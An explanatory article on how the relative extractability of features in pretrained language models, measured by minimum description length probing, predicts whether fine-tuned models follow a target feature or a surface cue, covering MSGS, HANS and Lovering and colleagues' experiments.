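# How the extractability of features in pretrained language models predicts what they learn from ambiguous fine-tuning data

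## What is the problem when training data fits two rules?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Users then train it further for a particular task, often classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. The labelled examples for such a task usually fit more than one rule. If the favourable reviews in the training set are also the long ones, "label the favourable reviews 1" and "label the long reviews 1" fit the examples equally well. But the two rules give different labels to a short favourable review, and the trained model will still choose one. Researchers study which rule a model learns and whether they can predict it before the further training starts.

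### Pretraining, fine-tuning and features

Most of the early experiments used BERT, a model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, using two exercises that need no human labels. In the first, they picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. In the second, they trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. To fine-tune the model for a particular task, they added one new output layer and then adjusted all the network's parameters (110 million in the smaller version) on labelled examples. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single machine-learning processor, so most of what a fine-tuned BERT can represent about language comes from pretraining.

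In this literature, a feature is a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains the word 'the'" or "the main verb ends in -ing". The network represents a sentence as a set of vectors, one list of numbers per word piece, and no single number corresponds to a feature in any obvious way. To test whether the vectors encode a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the feature from the vectors. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

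Whether a model will rely on that information is a separate question. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Which Features Matter* that any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many rules. A learner's preference among those rules is called its inductive bias. Recurrent neural networks, for example, can represent any rule but tend towards rules that depend on neighbouring words. Some of this bias comes from the architecture. Pretraining can add to it by setting the weights from which fine-tuning begins, and so influencing which rules fine-tuning reaches most readily.

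### A worked example

Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) to observe such preferences directly. In one of its tasks, the label is 1 when the main verb is in the "-ing" form and 0 otherwise. The form of the main verb is the target feature, the one the experimenters want the model to use. But every training sentence with label 1 also contains the word "the", and none with label 0 does. The presence of "the" is a surface cue, a competing feature that fits the training labels just as well.

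Two yes-or-no features give four kinds of sentence:

| | Contains "the" | Does not contain "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb in "-ing" (label 1) | Both features. Used for training. "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." | Target only. Used for testing. "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children." |
| Main verb not in "-ing" (label 0) | Cue only. Used for testing. "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children." | Neither feature. Used for training. "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase." |

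Training uses only the cells where the two features agree, which makes the data ambiguous. The sentence with neither feature contains an "-ing" verb, "destroying", but in a subordinate clause, so a model cannot follow the target rule by detecting "-ing" anywhere in the sentence. It has to identify the main verb.

The test uses the cells where the features disagree. A model that goes by the main verb gets every test sentence right, and a model that goes by "the" gets every one wrong. Guessing produces a score of about 50%, so a score near zero is a sign that the model is consistently applying the rule based on "the". The test sentences also follow different templates from the training sentences, so memorising a sentence pattern does not help. Experimenters can add counterexamples to the cue by moving a few sentences from the disagreeing cells into the training set, labelled according to the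 target feature.

RoBERTa, a successor of BERT pretrained on roughly 30 billion words, usually relies on the linguistic feature in tasks with this cue, while versions pretrained on a billion words or fewer do not.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same construction with a larger model in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 on arithmetic examples whose answer always equaled both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. For the test pair 17 and 5, those rules give 19 and 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's answers matched "first plus two" in 65.3% of test cases and "second minus two" in the other 34.7%. The training examples fit both rules equally well, so the preference for the first rule must have come from the model, the format of the inputs or chance in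 training.

### BERT and the word-overlap shortcut

The best-known case of this problem arose unintentionally in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, showed crowdworkers a sentence and asked them to write one that was definitely correct given the first, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The resulting dataset, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs.

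McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. This shortcut works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but fails if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". To detect the shortcut, they generated HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis always consists of words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs (both features, in the terms of the table above) but not in the other half (cue only). HANS also distinguishes two narrower kinds of overlap, in which the hypothesis is either an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", or a complete grammatical unit of it, as with "If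 the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it was nearly perfect wherever the shortcut gives the right answer and far below the chance level of 50% wherever it does not. *UNMASK* (2026), a recent study of shortcuts in text classifiers, includes the same test of an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, averaged over three runs, and the failure is at least as bad:

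| Kind of overlap in HANS | Entailed pairs, McCoy and colleagues | Non-entailed pairs, McCoy and colleagues | Non-entailed pairs, *UNMASK* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, any order | 95% | 16% | 9.5% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Grammatical unit | 98% | 16% | 5.3% |

McCoy and colleagues' BERT model scored 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"). It did better on some other patterns, getting about half right on clauses under "if" or "unless", so it did not always apply the shortcut. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, with crowdworkers getting 76% right and linguists 97%. But crowdworkers did equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, while almost all of BERT's errors were on non-entailed pairs.

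The 0% figure does not hold for every fine-tuning run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. BERT therefore has a strong tendency to fail HANS, but the result of any single run depends a good deal on chance.

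Why would MNLI teach the shortcut? McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full word overlap that support it and 261 that contradict it, or about 90% against 10%. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted again on a very slightly smaller version of the training set and got nearly the same split. Their counts, with the right-hand column filled in by subtraction, sort MNLI into the same four cells as before:

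| | All hypothesis words occur in the premise | Some do not |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,139 (both) | 128,402 (target only) |
| Neutral or contradiction | 241 (cue only) | 260,940 (neither) |

MNLI is a looser case than the MSGS task. Most entailed pairs lack full overlap, so BERT must have learned other ways of recognising entailment, and the shortcut covers only a small part of the data. The cue-only cell is also not empty, but its 241 pairs make up about 0.06% of the training set, so a model that got them all wrong would lose only that much accuracy. Even these pairs are weak evidence against the shortcut. Of the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can handle those with a separate negation cue while keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

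Zhang and Pavlick also fine-tuned a newer and much larger model, Llama-2-7B, on data with no counterexamples. They chose machine-written pairs so that every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did, which left only the "both" and "neither" cells. As training went on, the model's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs with word overlap fell towards zero.

### The conflict with probing

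Probing studies from the same year suggest that BERT had learned enough about sentence structure to tell who visited whom, so a lack of that knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the HANS result. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) froze BERT's parameters, so that the model could not adapt to the task, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on its vectors. One task was semantic role labelling, in which the probe receives the vectors for a verb and a phrase and predicts the phrase's role in the event. In "Mary pushed John", for example, Mary is the one pushing and John the one pushed. With the smaller BERT, the probe reached an F1 score of 91.3, where F1 is a combined measure of missed and false labels and 100 is perfect. The same probe reached 75.4 on BERT's initial word vectors, which take no account of the surrounding sentence, so BERT's processing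 of that sentence added about 16 points.

A model that represents semantic roles has the information it needs to distinguish the meanings of the swapped sentences, because the doctor is the visitor in one and the person visited in the other. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the relevant syntactic information, but that MNLI did not make clear how to apply it to inference. They thought it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased this information, because MNLI is so much smaller than the pretraining corpus.

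*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) examines whether BERT's representations lack the relevant syntactic information, or contain it but fine-tuning fails to connect it to the task. Adding a small number of examples of one construction to the training data made BERT more sensitive to syntax beyond that construction, which would be surprising if the information were missing. Passive sentences were a possible exception, as pretraining may not have taught BERT enough about them.

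The two kinds of evidence also conflict less directly than they seem to. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to trace where BERT's layers encode syntax and semantic roles, but warned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". A role-labelling probe also gets considerable help, because its training examples carry role labels and the verb and the phrase are already marked out. A model learning from MNLI sees only whole sentence pairs with one label each, and has to compare roles across the two sentences without any hint that roles matter. A high probing score therefore shows that the information is available, but not how much work a model must do to use it for another task.

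### The proposed answer

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would rely on a weak feature when a stronger one is extractable from its representations and justified by its training data. They hypothesized that a model relies on the feature that is easier to extract unless the training data contains enough evidence against it.

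Extractability here means how little data and effort a classifier needs to detect a feature, starting from the pretrained model. It is measured in bits, as a minimum description length. This measure can distinguish features even when a probe's final accuracy does not. For example, a classifier may learn to detect both "the word 'dog' occurs" and "'dog' is the subject of 'run'" with high accuracy, but need far more examples for the second. The "reason not to" is the share of training examples in which the cue appears without the target feature. The hypothesis is that the easier the target feature is to extract relative to the cue, the smaller this share needs to be.

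On this account, the probing results and the HANS result are compatible. BERT's vectors encode semantic roles, but whether a word occurs in both sentences is presumably much easier to extract than who did what to whom, and 241 counterexamples among almost 400,000 training pairs were too few to overcome that difference. The account can at best predict a tendency, since 100 fine-tuning runs turned out differently even though they all started from the same pretrained BERT, with the same extractability for each feature. Experiments can test its prediction that a model should learn the target rule from very few counterexamples, or none, when pretraining has made the target feature at least as easy to extract as the cue.

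## How is the extractability of a feature measured?

To test that prediction, researchers need to measure how easily a classifier can detect a feature. Probe accuracy hides most of the differences that matter here. Lovering and colleagues built 20 fine-tuning datasets, each of which pairs a grammatical target feature with a surface cue. When they trained BERT on the target feature alone, it reached more than 99% accuracy in all 20 cases, so by accuracy all the targets are about equally easy. They used minimum description length instead, which ranged from 93 bits for the target feature that was easiest to extract from BERT to 443 bits for the hardest.

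### Why accuracy is too coarse

Accuracy measures how well a classifier performs after training, but not how many examples it needed, so it can rank two tasks in the wrong order. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the vectors of ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network from 2018. One probe predicted each word's part of speech, and another predicted an arbitrary tag, drawn at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept the same wherever the word occurred. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on arbitrary tags. The arbitrary tags depend only on the word, so a large enough probe can memorise them, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe can't tell which without context. But memorising thousands of unrelated tags takes a lot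 of data. The description length was 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 bits for arbitrary tags.

### The online code

These bit counts are lengths of an imaginary message. Alice and Bob both have the sentences (or the model's vectors for them), but only Alice has the feature labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the feature is easy to detect, a classifier trained on a few labels can predict most of the others, and Alice has little left to send. The minimum description length (MDL) is the length of the shortest such message. Voita and Titov estimate it with an online code:

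1. Alice and Bob agree on a classifier, its starting weights, a training procedure and a division of the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block uncompressed. For a yes-or-no feature, this takes one bit per label.
3. Both of them train the classifier on the labels sent so far. They start from the same weights and use the same data, so they end up with identical classifiers, and Alice never has to send the weights.
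4. Alice uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block. Each label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat step 4 until no labels remain.

A label costs 0.014 bits if the classifier gave it a probability of 99%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. This cost is the log-loss that classifiers minimise in training anyway, so nobody has to build the code or send a message. Researchers train the classifier on larger and larger parts of the data, record its loss on the block that follows, and add up:

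*L* = *n*₁ log₂ *K* + *n*₂ℓ₂ + *n*₃ℓ₃ + …

Here *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the numbers of labels in each block, and *K* is the number of possible labels (2 for a yes-or-no feature). Each ℓ, starting with ℓ₂ for the second block, is the average loss per label on its block after training on all the blocks before it.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 sentences with yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The classifier learns the surface cue quickly and the target feature slowly:

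| Block | Labels | Cue, bits per label | Cue, total bits | Target, bits per label | Target, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | | 146 | | 430 |

Relative extractability is the MDL of the cue divided by the MDL of the target feature, here 146/430, or 0.34. A value below 1 means the cue is easier to extract. After more training, the classifier might detect both features almost perfectly, but the target feature would still have required about three times as many bits.

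The first block takes 100 bits for each feature, however easy the feature is to extract, and this brings the ratio closer to 1. Without that block the ratio would be 46/330, or 0.14, so it helps to keep the first block small.

The ratio also depends on the amount of data. With the same two learning curves, the first 200 labels would give 130 bits against 190, a ratio of 0.68, while 400 labels would give a ratio of 0.45. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, criticize MDL in general for this dependence. They show that MDL equals the area under the curve of loss against number of training examples, cut off at the size of the dataset, and that moving the cut-off can reverse a ranking of representations.

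Their example compares two representations of a string of bits whose label follows an exact but hidden rule. One is a noisy copy of the label, correct perhaps 90% of the time, so a classifier can reach 90% accuracy immediately but never exceed it. The other is the raw string, which is of little use until the classifier has seen about as many independent examples as the string has bits. The classifier can then learn the rule exactly. MDL favours the noisy copy on small datasets and the raw string on large ones.

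Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that do not depend on the size of the dataset. Both require the researcher to choose an acceptable level of loss. One counts the examples a classifier needs to reach that level, and the other adds up only the loss above it. Relative extractability does depend on dataset size, so values from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used similar amounts of data.

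### How Lovering and colleagues computed it

Voita and Titov froze ELMo and trained a small network on its vectors. Lovering and colleagues instead let training adjust all the model's weights, as fine-tuning does. Their codelength therefore measures how quickly the whole model learns a feature when no other feature competes with it. This is closer to what they wanted to predict than a measurement on frozen vectors, but it takes a lot of computation because each block requires a new round of training.

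They list ten block sizes, from 0.1% of the data to 25%, most of them about twice as large as the one before. These match the first ten blocks of Voita and Titov's schedule and add up to half the data. The schedule's eleventh block covers the other half, and leaving it out gives the early stages of learning more weight in the total.

To measure the extractability of a single feature, a classifier is trained to separate two groups of sentences that differ only in that feature. For the surface cue, Lovering and colleagues compared sentences that have only the cue with sentences that have neither feature. The same approach for the target feature would compare sentences that have only the target with sentences that have neither, but target-only sentences are often hard to write. For example, one of their target features is whether a word like "ever" occurs where the grammar allows it, as in "No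 student who was wrong ever resigned". One of the cues is the presence of "no" or "not". Negation is the most common way to make "ever" grammatical, so it is hard to write many sentences that have the target feature without the cue.

They therefore trained the classifier to separate cue-only sentences, such as the ungrammatical "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", from sentences with both features. Both kinds of sentence contain the cue, so the classifier cannot use it to tell them apart.

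They checked this shortcut on synthetic data, where target-only examples are easy to generate. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, the cue was the presence of the number 2, and the classifier was a small recurrent network without pretraining. The table gives the MDL of four target features in thousands of bits:

| Target feature | Direct method (target-only against neither) | Shortcut (cue-only against both) |
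|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 193.92 | 175.74 |
| It has the same number twice in a row somewhere | 248.68 | 242.19 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 607.46 | 397.64 |

Both methods rank the features in the same order, but the shortcut makes the hardest one look about a third easier to extract. The shortcut is therefore more reliable for ranking features than for measuring the differences between them. The check covered only four features and a network that had not been pretrained, so it is an assumption that the shortcut works equally well for BERT and English sentences.

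Lovering and colleagues also computed an alternative to MDL, the area under the classifier's validation loss curve, which tracks its loss on held-out examples. The calculation is similar to the online code. The two measures showed the same overall trends but sometimes gave different results for particular models.

### How a code can be longer than the labels

Some of the synthetic results look impossibly high. The training sets had 200,000 examples, so Alice could send all the labels uncompressed in 200,000 bits. But sending the labels for the rule about the first and last numbers took 398,000 bits by one method and 607,000 by the other.

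Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting on the small early blocks. A network trained on the first 200 sequences can memorise their labels without learning the rule, and then make confident predictions about new sequences that are no more accurate than guesses. Suppose it gives 99% probability to each of its answers and is right half the time. Encoding a label then takes 0.014 bits when the answer is right and 6.6 bits when it is wrong, an average of 3.3 bits per label. A classifier that gave both labels a probability of 50% would be no more accurate but would need only 1 bit per label.

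Alice could avoid the problem by sending such blocks uncompressed. The published figures include the excess, so the highest ones partly measure overconfidence. Two of the synthetic features have a relative extractability of 0.001, but this does not show that they are a thousand times harder to extract.

### Does the probe measure the model or itself?

The arbitrary tags in the ELMo experiment come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang argued that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a model's vectors, as long as the vectors preserve the input. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned in its own training rather than what the model had already learned. They called the arbitrary tagging a control task, and defined selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its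 accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the added capacity mostly helped it memorise. With only 10 hidden units, the probe scored 97.2% and 80.6%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, can also change conclusions about the model. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer has slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

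Researchers still use this check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends it because high accuracy alone may reflect the probe's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which of a model's internal states will lead to success when researchers patch them in. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

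Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they do not resemble natural language, because they give a word like "love" the same label every time it appears, and that the best model for them is one that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting method scored 74.5% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, yet it was the most selective in a separate test. One possible reason is that the vectors themselves encode which word they stand for, so a high control-task score need not come from the probe alone.

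MDL partly solves this problem, because memorising takes many examples and so adds many bits to the code. Voita and Titov repeated their comparison on ELMo's lowest layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags than for parts of speech in eight of them, but the arbitrary tags had the longer code in all ten. Codelength was also more stable between training runs. When only the random seed changed, the first and second contextual layers swapped places in accuracy (97.48% against 97.31% in one run, 97.38% against 97.48% in another), but their codelengths remained clearly different.

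The objection has less force for relative extractability than for claims about what a model "knows". Lovering and colleagues want to know how much learning the feature takes, so they do not need to separate what BERT already represented from what it learned during the measurement. The objection applies again if someone wants to attribute a low codelength to pretraining, which requires a comparison with an untrained network, such as the one Voita and Titov made for semantic roles. A probe on ELMo's first contextual layer scored 91.9% with a codelength of 212,000 bits, while the same probe on a version with random weights above the word vectors scored 84.4% with a codelength of 365,000 bits. Pretraining therefore shortened the codelength by about 40% on this task.

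### Biased datasets, and whether MDL adds anything

Small gaps in accuracy between trained and untrained networks were one of the main reasons for moving to MDL. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute these gaps to the datasets rather than to accuracy as a measure. They examined 17 widely used probing datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label. In one part-of-speech dataset this was true of 98% of the test items, so a probe could label them correctly by memorizing the training data.

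They then removed these items and tested ordinary probes again. On that part-of-speech dataset, a linear probe scored 82% with BERT's vectors and 17% with those of a randomly initialised BERT. On semantic roles, it scored 68% and 44%. But when the task was to predict whether two words are directly related grammatically, it scored 64% and 63% on one of the two datasets, and on a pronoun task it scored slightly higher with the random network's vectors.

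From this, Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that MDL may be unnecessary for large probing datasets. They also argue from theory that the description length for a simple classifier is approximately the sum of a term for its errors and a term for its complexity. With many examples, the complexity term depends almost entirely on the number of parameters and examples. If two sets of vectors go into the same classifier with the same amount of data, the complexity term is the same for both, and only the error term can differ.

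But Voita and Titov's results show that codelength and final accuracy can disagree even when there is plenty of data. Their ELMo probe had about 950,000 training labels, and on the lowest layer it was more accurate for the arbitrary tags than for the parts of speech, although its codelength was shorter for the parts of speech. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also say that they are not criticising MDL probes in general. Their argument is about comparing networks on large datasets, whereas relative extractability compares two features in one network. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, accuracy could not separate the target features at all.

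The warning about datasets still applies, because Lovering and colleagues generated their sentences from templates. If a template contains another regularity that predicts the feature, the measured codelength will be too low for the feature they meant to test.

Plain probe accuracy can still help predict a model's overall performance after fine-tuning. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) used it to predict how well 25 models (five originals and 20 deliberately damaged versions of four of them) would do on six language tasks. Using three probe accuracies as predictors gave 42% to 81% less error than using random numbers. The probes with the highest accuracy were not always the most useful for prediction. However, Zhu and colleagues chose the best three accuracies for each task out of 84, which allows more than 95,000 combinations, so the reductions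 are probably too optimistic. It is also hard to tell from overall performance which rule a model will adopt when two rules fit the fine-tuning data.

### A Bayesian alternative

All these measurements depend on the choice of classifier, or probe. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) includes that choice in the calculation. It treats a set of vectors and a probe as a single model and computes that model's evidence, a standard quantity in Bayesian statistics. The evidence is the probability of the observed labels, averaged over all possible settings of the probe's weights, with each setting weighted by how plausible it was before the data came in.

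The evidence is highest for a probe of intermediate flexibility. A probe that is too simple gives the observed labels a low probability under any setting, and one that is too flexible could produce almost any labels, so only a small share of its settings fit the observed labels. Immer and colleagues calculate the evidence for linear probes and for networks with one or two hidden layers, at different strengths of regularisation, and take the highest value as their measure of the inductive bias that the vectors provide for the task.

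The evidence is closely related to MDL. The probability of a whole set of labels is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking −log₂ turns this product into a sum of codelengths, one per label, as in an online code with blocks of one label. But each prediction averages over many possible probes instead of relying on one trained classifier. This should reduce the overconfidence that inflated the synthetic codelengths, although the evidence is only approximate for neural probes.

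Immer and colleagues tested the method on 28 tasks. Random vectors never beat pretrained ones, and the best type of probe varied with the task and the vectors. Linear probes, which many researchers had preferred for their simplicity, were seldom the best choice for properties of single words, and they could also overfit. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector built from its parts, had higher evidence than BERT for some of these properties, including verb tense. In Turkish, where words carry long chains of endings, it had higher evidence for every single-word property tested.

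The method measures something somewhat different from what Lovering and colleagues measured. It scores how well a set of vectors suits a task, using whatever features the probe can use, without distinguishing a target feature from a surface cue. In the MSGS example, the main verb ends in "-ing" exactly when the sentence contains "the", so the evidence for the training labels is a single number that covers both rules. To predict which rule a model will adopt, a researcher would have to label sentences for each feature separately and compare the evidence for the two sets of labels.

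## Does relative extractability predict which feature a fine-tuned model uses?

Relative extractability predicts feature use moderately to strongly in four pretrained models, on sentences generated from templates. Lovering and colleagues took 20 pairs of features, each with a target feature and a surface cue. They measured how easily each model could extract both features and how many counterexamples it needed before it stopped following the cue. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT. They first tested the idea on artificial sequences, where they fully controlled both features.

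### Sequences of numbers

Lovering and colleagues reused the ten-number sequences and the small recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), from their check of the MDL method, with the number 2 as the cue. Half of the 200,000 training sequences had both the cue and the target feature and were labeled 1, and the other half had neither and were labeled 0. They then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target feature and so were labeled 0. They tested the network on 1,000 sequences for each of the four combinations of cue and target feature (both, neither, or only one of the two).

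The easiest target was whether the sequence contains a 1. It takes 0.29 kilobits to extract, compared with 0.36 for the cue, so the two are about equally easy. With this target, the network made no errors on any kind of test sequence once 200 training sequences (0.1%) were counterexamples.

The other three targets take between 400 and 1,100 times as many bits as the cue, although overconfident predictions inflate those figures. When the target was a repeated number, either at the start of the sequence or anywhere in it, performance lagged until counterexamples made up a large part of the data. When the target was matching first and last numbers, the network did not learn to rely on the target alone, even with that many counterexamples.

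Networks with harder targets learned to correctly label sequences that had both features, but they kept making errors on sequences that had the target feature without a 2. The training data contained no such sequences. The counterexamples contradict the rule "label 1 if there is a 2", but "label 1 if the target feature is present" and "label 1 if the target feature and a 2 are both present" still fit every training label. The training data therefore stays ambiguous however many of these counterexamples it contains.

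Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, had already studied this problem with the same cue and the same four targets. They trained 1,191 networks and varied the numbers of cue-only and target-only counterexamples separately. Cue-only counterexamples made the networks much better on cue-only test sequences but had no significant effect on target-only ones. For the target "a repeated number anywhere", adding cue-only counterexamples never reduced the errors on target-only sequences when the training data had ten or fewer target-only sequences.

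In that study, too, accuracy fell as the target's codelength rose across all four features. But slight differences in the networks and measurement methods were enough to swap the two hardest features between the studies. Jha and colleagues measured about 250 kilobits for a repeated number anywhere and 120 for equal first and last numbers, whereas the later study's figures are 242 and 398.

The synthetic experiment is also a weak test of a graded relationship between relative extractability and feature use, because relative extractability was 1.26 for one target and 0.001 or 0.002 for the other three. In the final version of their paper, Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with wider variation would strengthen the result.

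### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The natural-language experiments cover a wider range. The task was to label English sentences as grammatical (1) or ungrammatical (0), and the target feature was always whether the sentence obeys a particular rule of grammar. Lovering and colleagues used three rules:

- **Subject-verb agreement:** The verb has to match its subject in number, even when another noun stands between them.
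- **Negative polarity items:** Words such as "ever" and "any" need a suitable context, usually a negation.
- **Filler-gap dependencies:** A verb such as "recognize" normally needs an object, but the object can be missing after a word like "what". "I know what you recognized" is grammatical, and "I know that you recognized" is not.

They then wrote templates in which every grammatical training sentence also has a surface cue and no ungrammatical one does. These are examples for one cue per rule:

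| Rule and cue | Both features (label 1) | Cue only (label 0) | Neither (label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement; the noun before the verb is singular | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." | "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman." | "The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman." |
| Polarity; the sentence contains "no" or "not" | "No student who was wrong ever resigned." | "The student who was not wrong ever resigned." | "The student who was wrong ever resigned." |
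| Filler-gap; the main verb is in the past tense | "I knew what he recognized yesterday." | "I knew what he recognized someone yesterday." | "I know that he recognized yesterday." |

Other cues were sentence length, the presence of particular words, and agreement between the verb and the nearest noun. Two of the rules had simpler and harder templates, which brought the totals to seven pairs for agreement, four for polarity and nine for filler-gap sentences. One of the nine has no added cue.

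For each pair, they started with 2,000 training sentences, half with both features and half with neither, and introduced counterexamples at the same seven rates as before. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 420 fine-tuning runs per model. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 (an OpenAI model that reads text from left to right), T5 (a Google model that turns one text into another) and an LSTM that used GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. Simpler models, including one that ignores word order, had failed in pilot studies, which suggests that the tasks require some grasp of sentence structure.

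The pairs differ greatly in relative extractability. These five give an idea of the range for BERT:

| Target feature | Cue | Target, bits | Cue, bits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | All nouns are singular | 292 | 15 | 0.05 |
| Agreement, harder version | The sentence begins with a word such as "often" | 181 | 12 | 0.07 |
| Filler-gap, simpler version | Tense | 278 | 159 | 0.57 |
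| Agreement, simpler version | The verb agrees with the nearest noun | 113 | 305 | 2.70 |
| Filler-gap, simpler version | All nouns are singular | 299 | 3,421 | 11.44 |

### How many counterexamples each pair needed

Lovering and colleagues summarised the results for each pair in one number, s-rate*, which is the lowest tested counterexample rate at which the fine-tuned model's F-score exceeds 0.99. The test set had 1,000 sentences with both features, 1,000 with neither and 1,000 with only the cue. A model that follows the cue perfectly would accept all the cue-only sentences and have an F-score of 0.67. A model that gets everything else right can misclassify about 20 cue-only sentences and still score above 0.99.

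If the hypothesis is correct, s-rate* should fall as relative extractability rises, so the correlation should be negative. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. The table has the correlations across all 20 pairs from an earlier version of the paper, with each codelength taken alone, with their ratio (the relative extractability) and with their difference (cue minus target):

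| Model | Target MDL alone | Cue MDL alone | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

All the ratios have the predicted sign. The final version changes the main outcome to the F-score averaged over all seven rates, which is easier to understand than s-rate* and should correlate positively with relative extractability. It also excludes pairs for which the model could not reach 90% accuracy on each feature in isolation. For the pretrained models this removed two pairs, almost certainly the two filler-gap pairs with the cue "all nouns are singular", since BERT needs ten times as many bits for those cues as for any other. A model that can barely detect a cue will not rely on it,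 and plain probing accuracy might also have predicted this.

Lovering and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the area under the validation loss curve in place of MDL. The correlations with the ratio then look like this:

| Model | s-rate*, all pairs | s-rate*, filtered pairs | Average F-score, filtered pairs | s-rate*, all pairs, loss curve instead of MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.79 | 0.79 | −0.64 |
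| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.71 | 0.83 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.55 | 0.57 | −0.81 |
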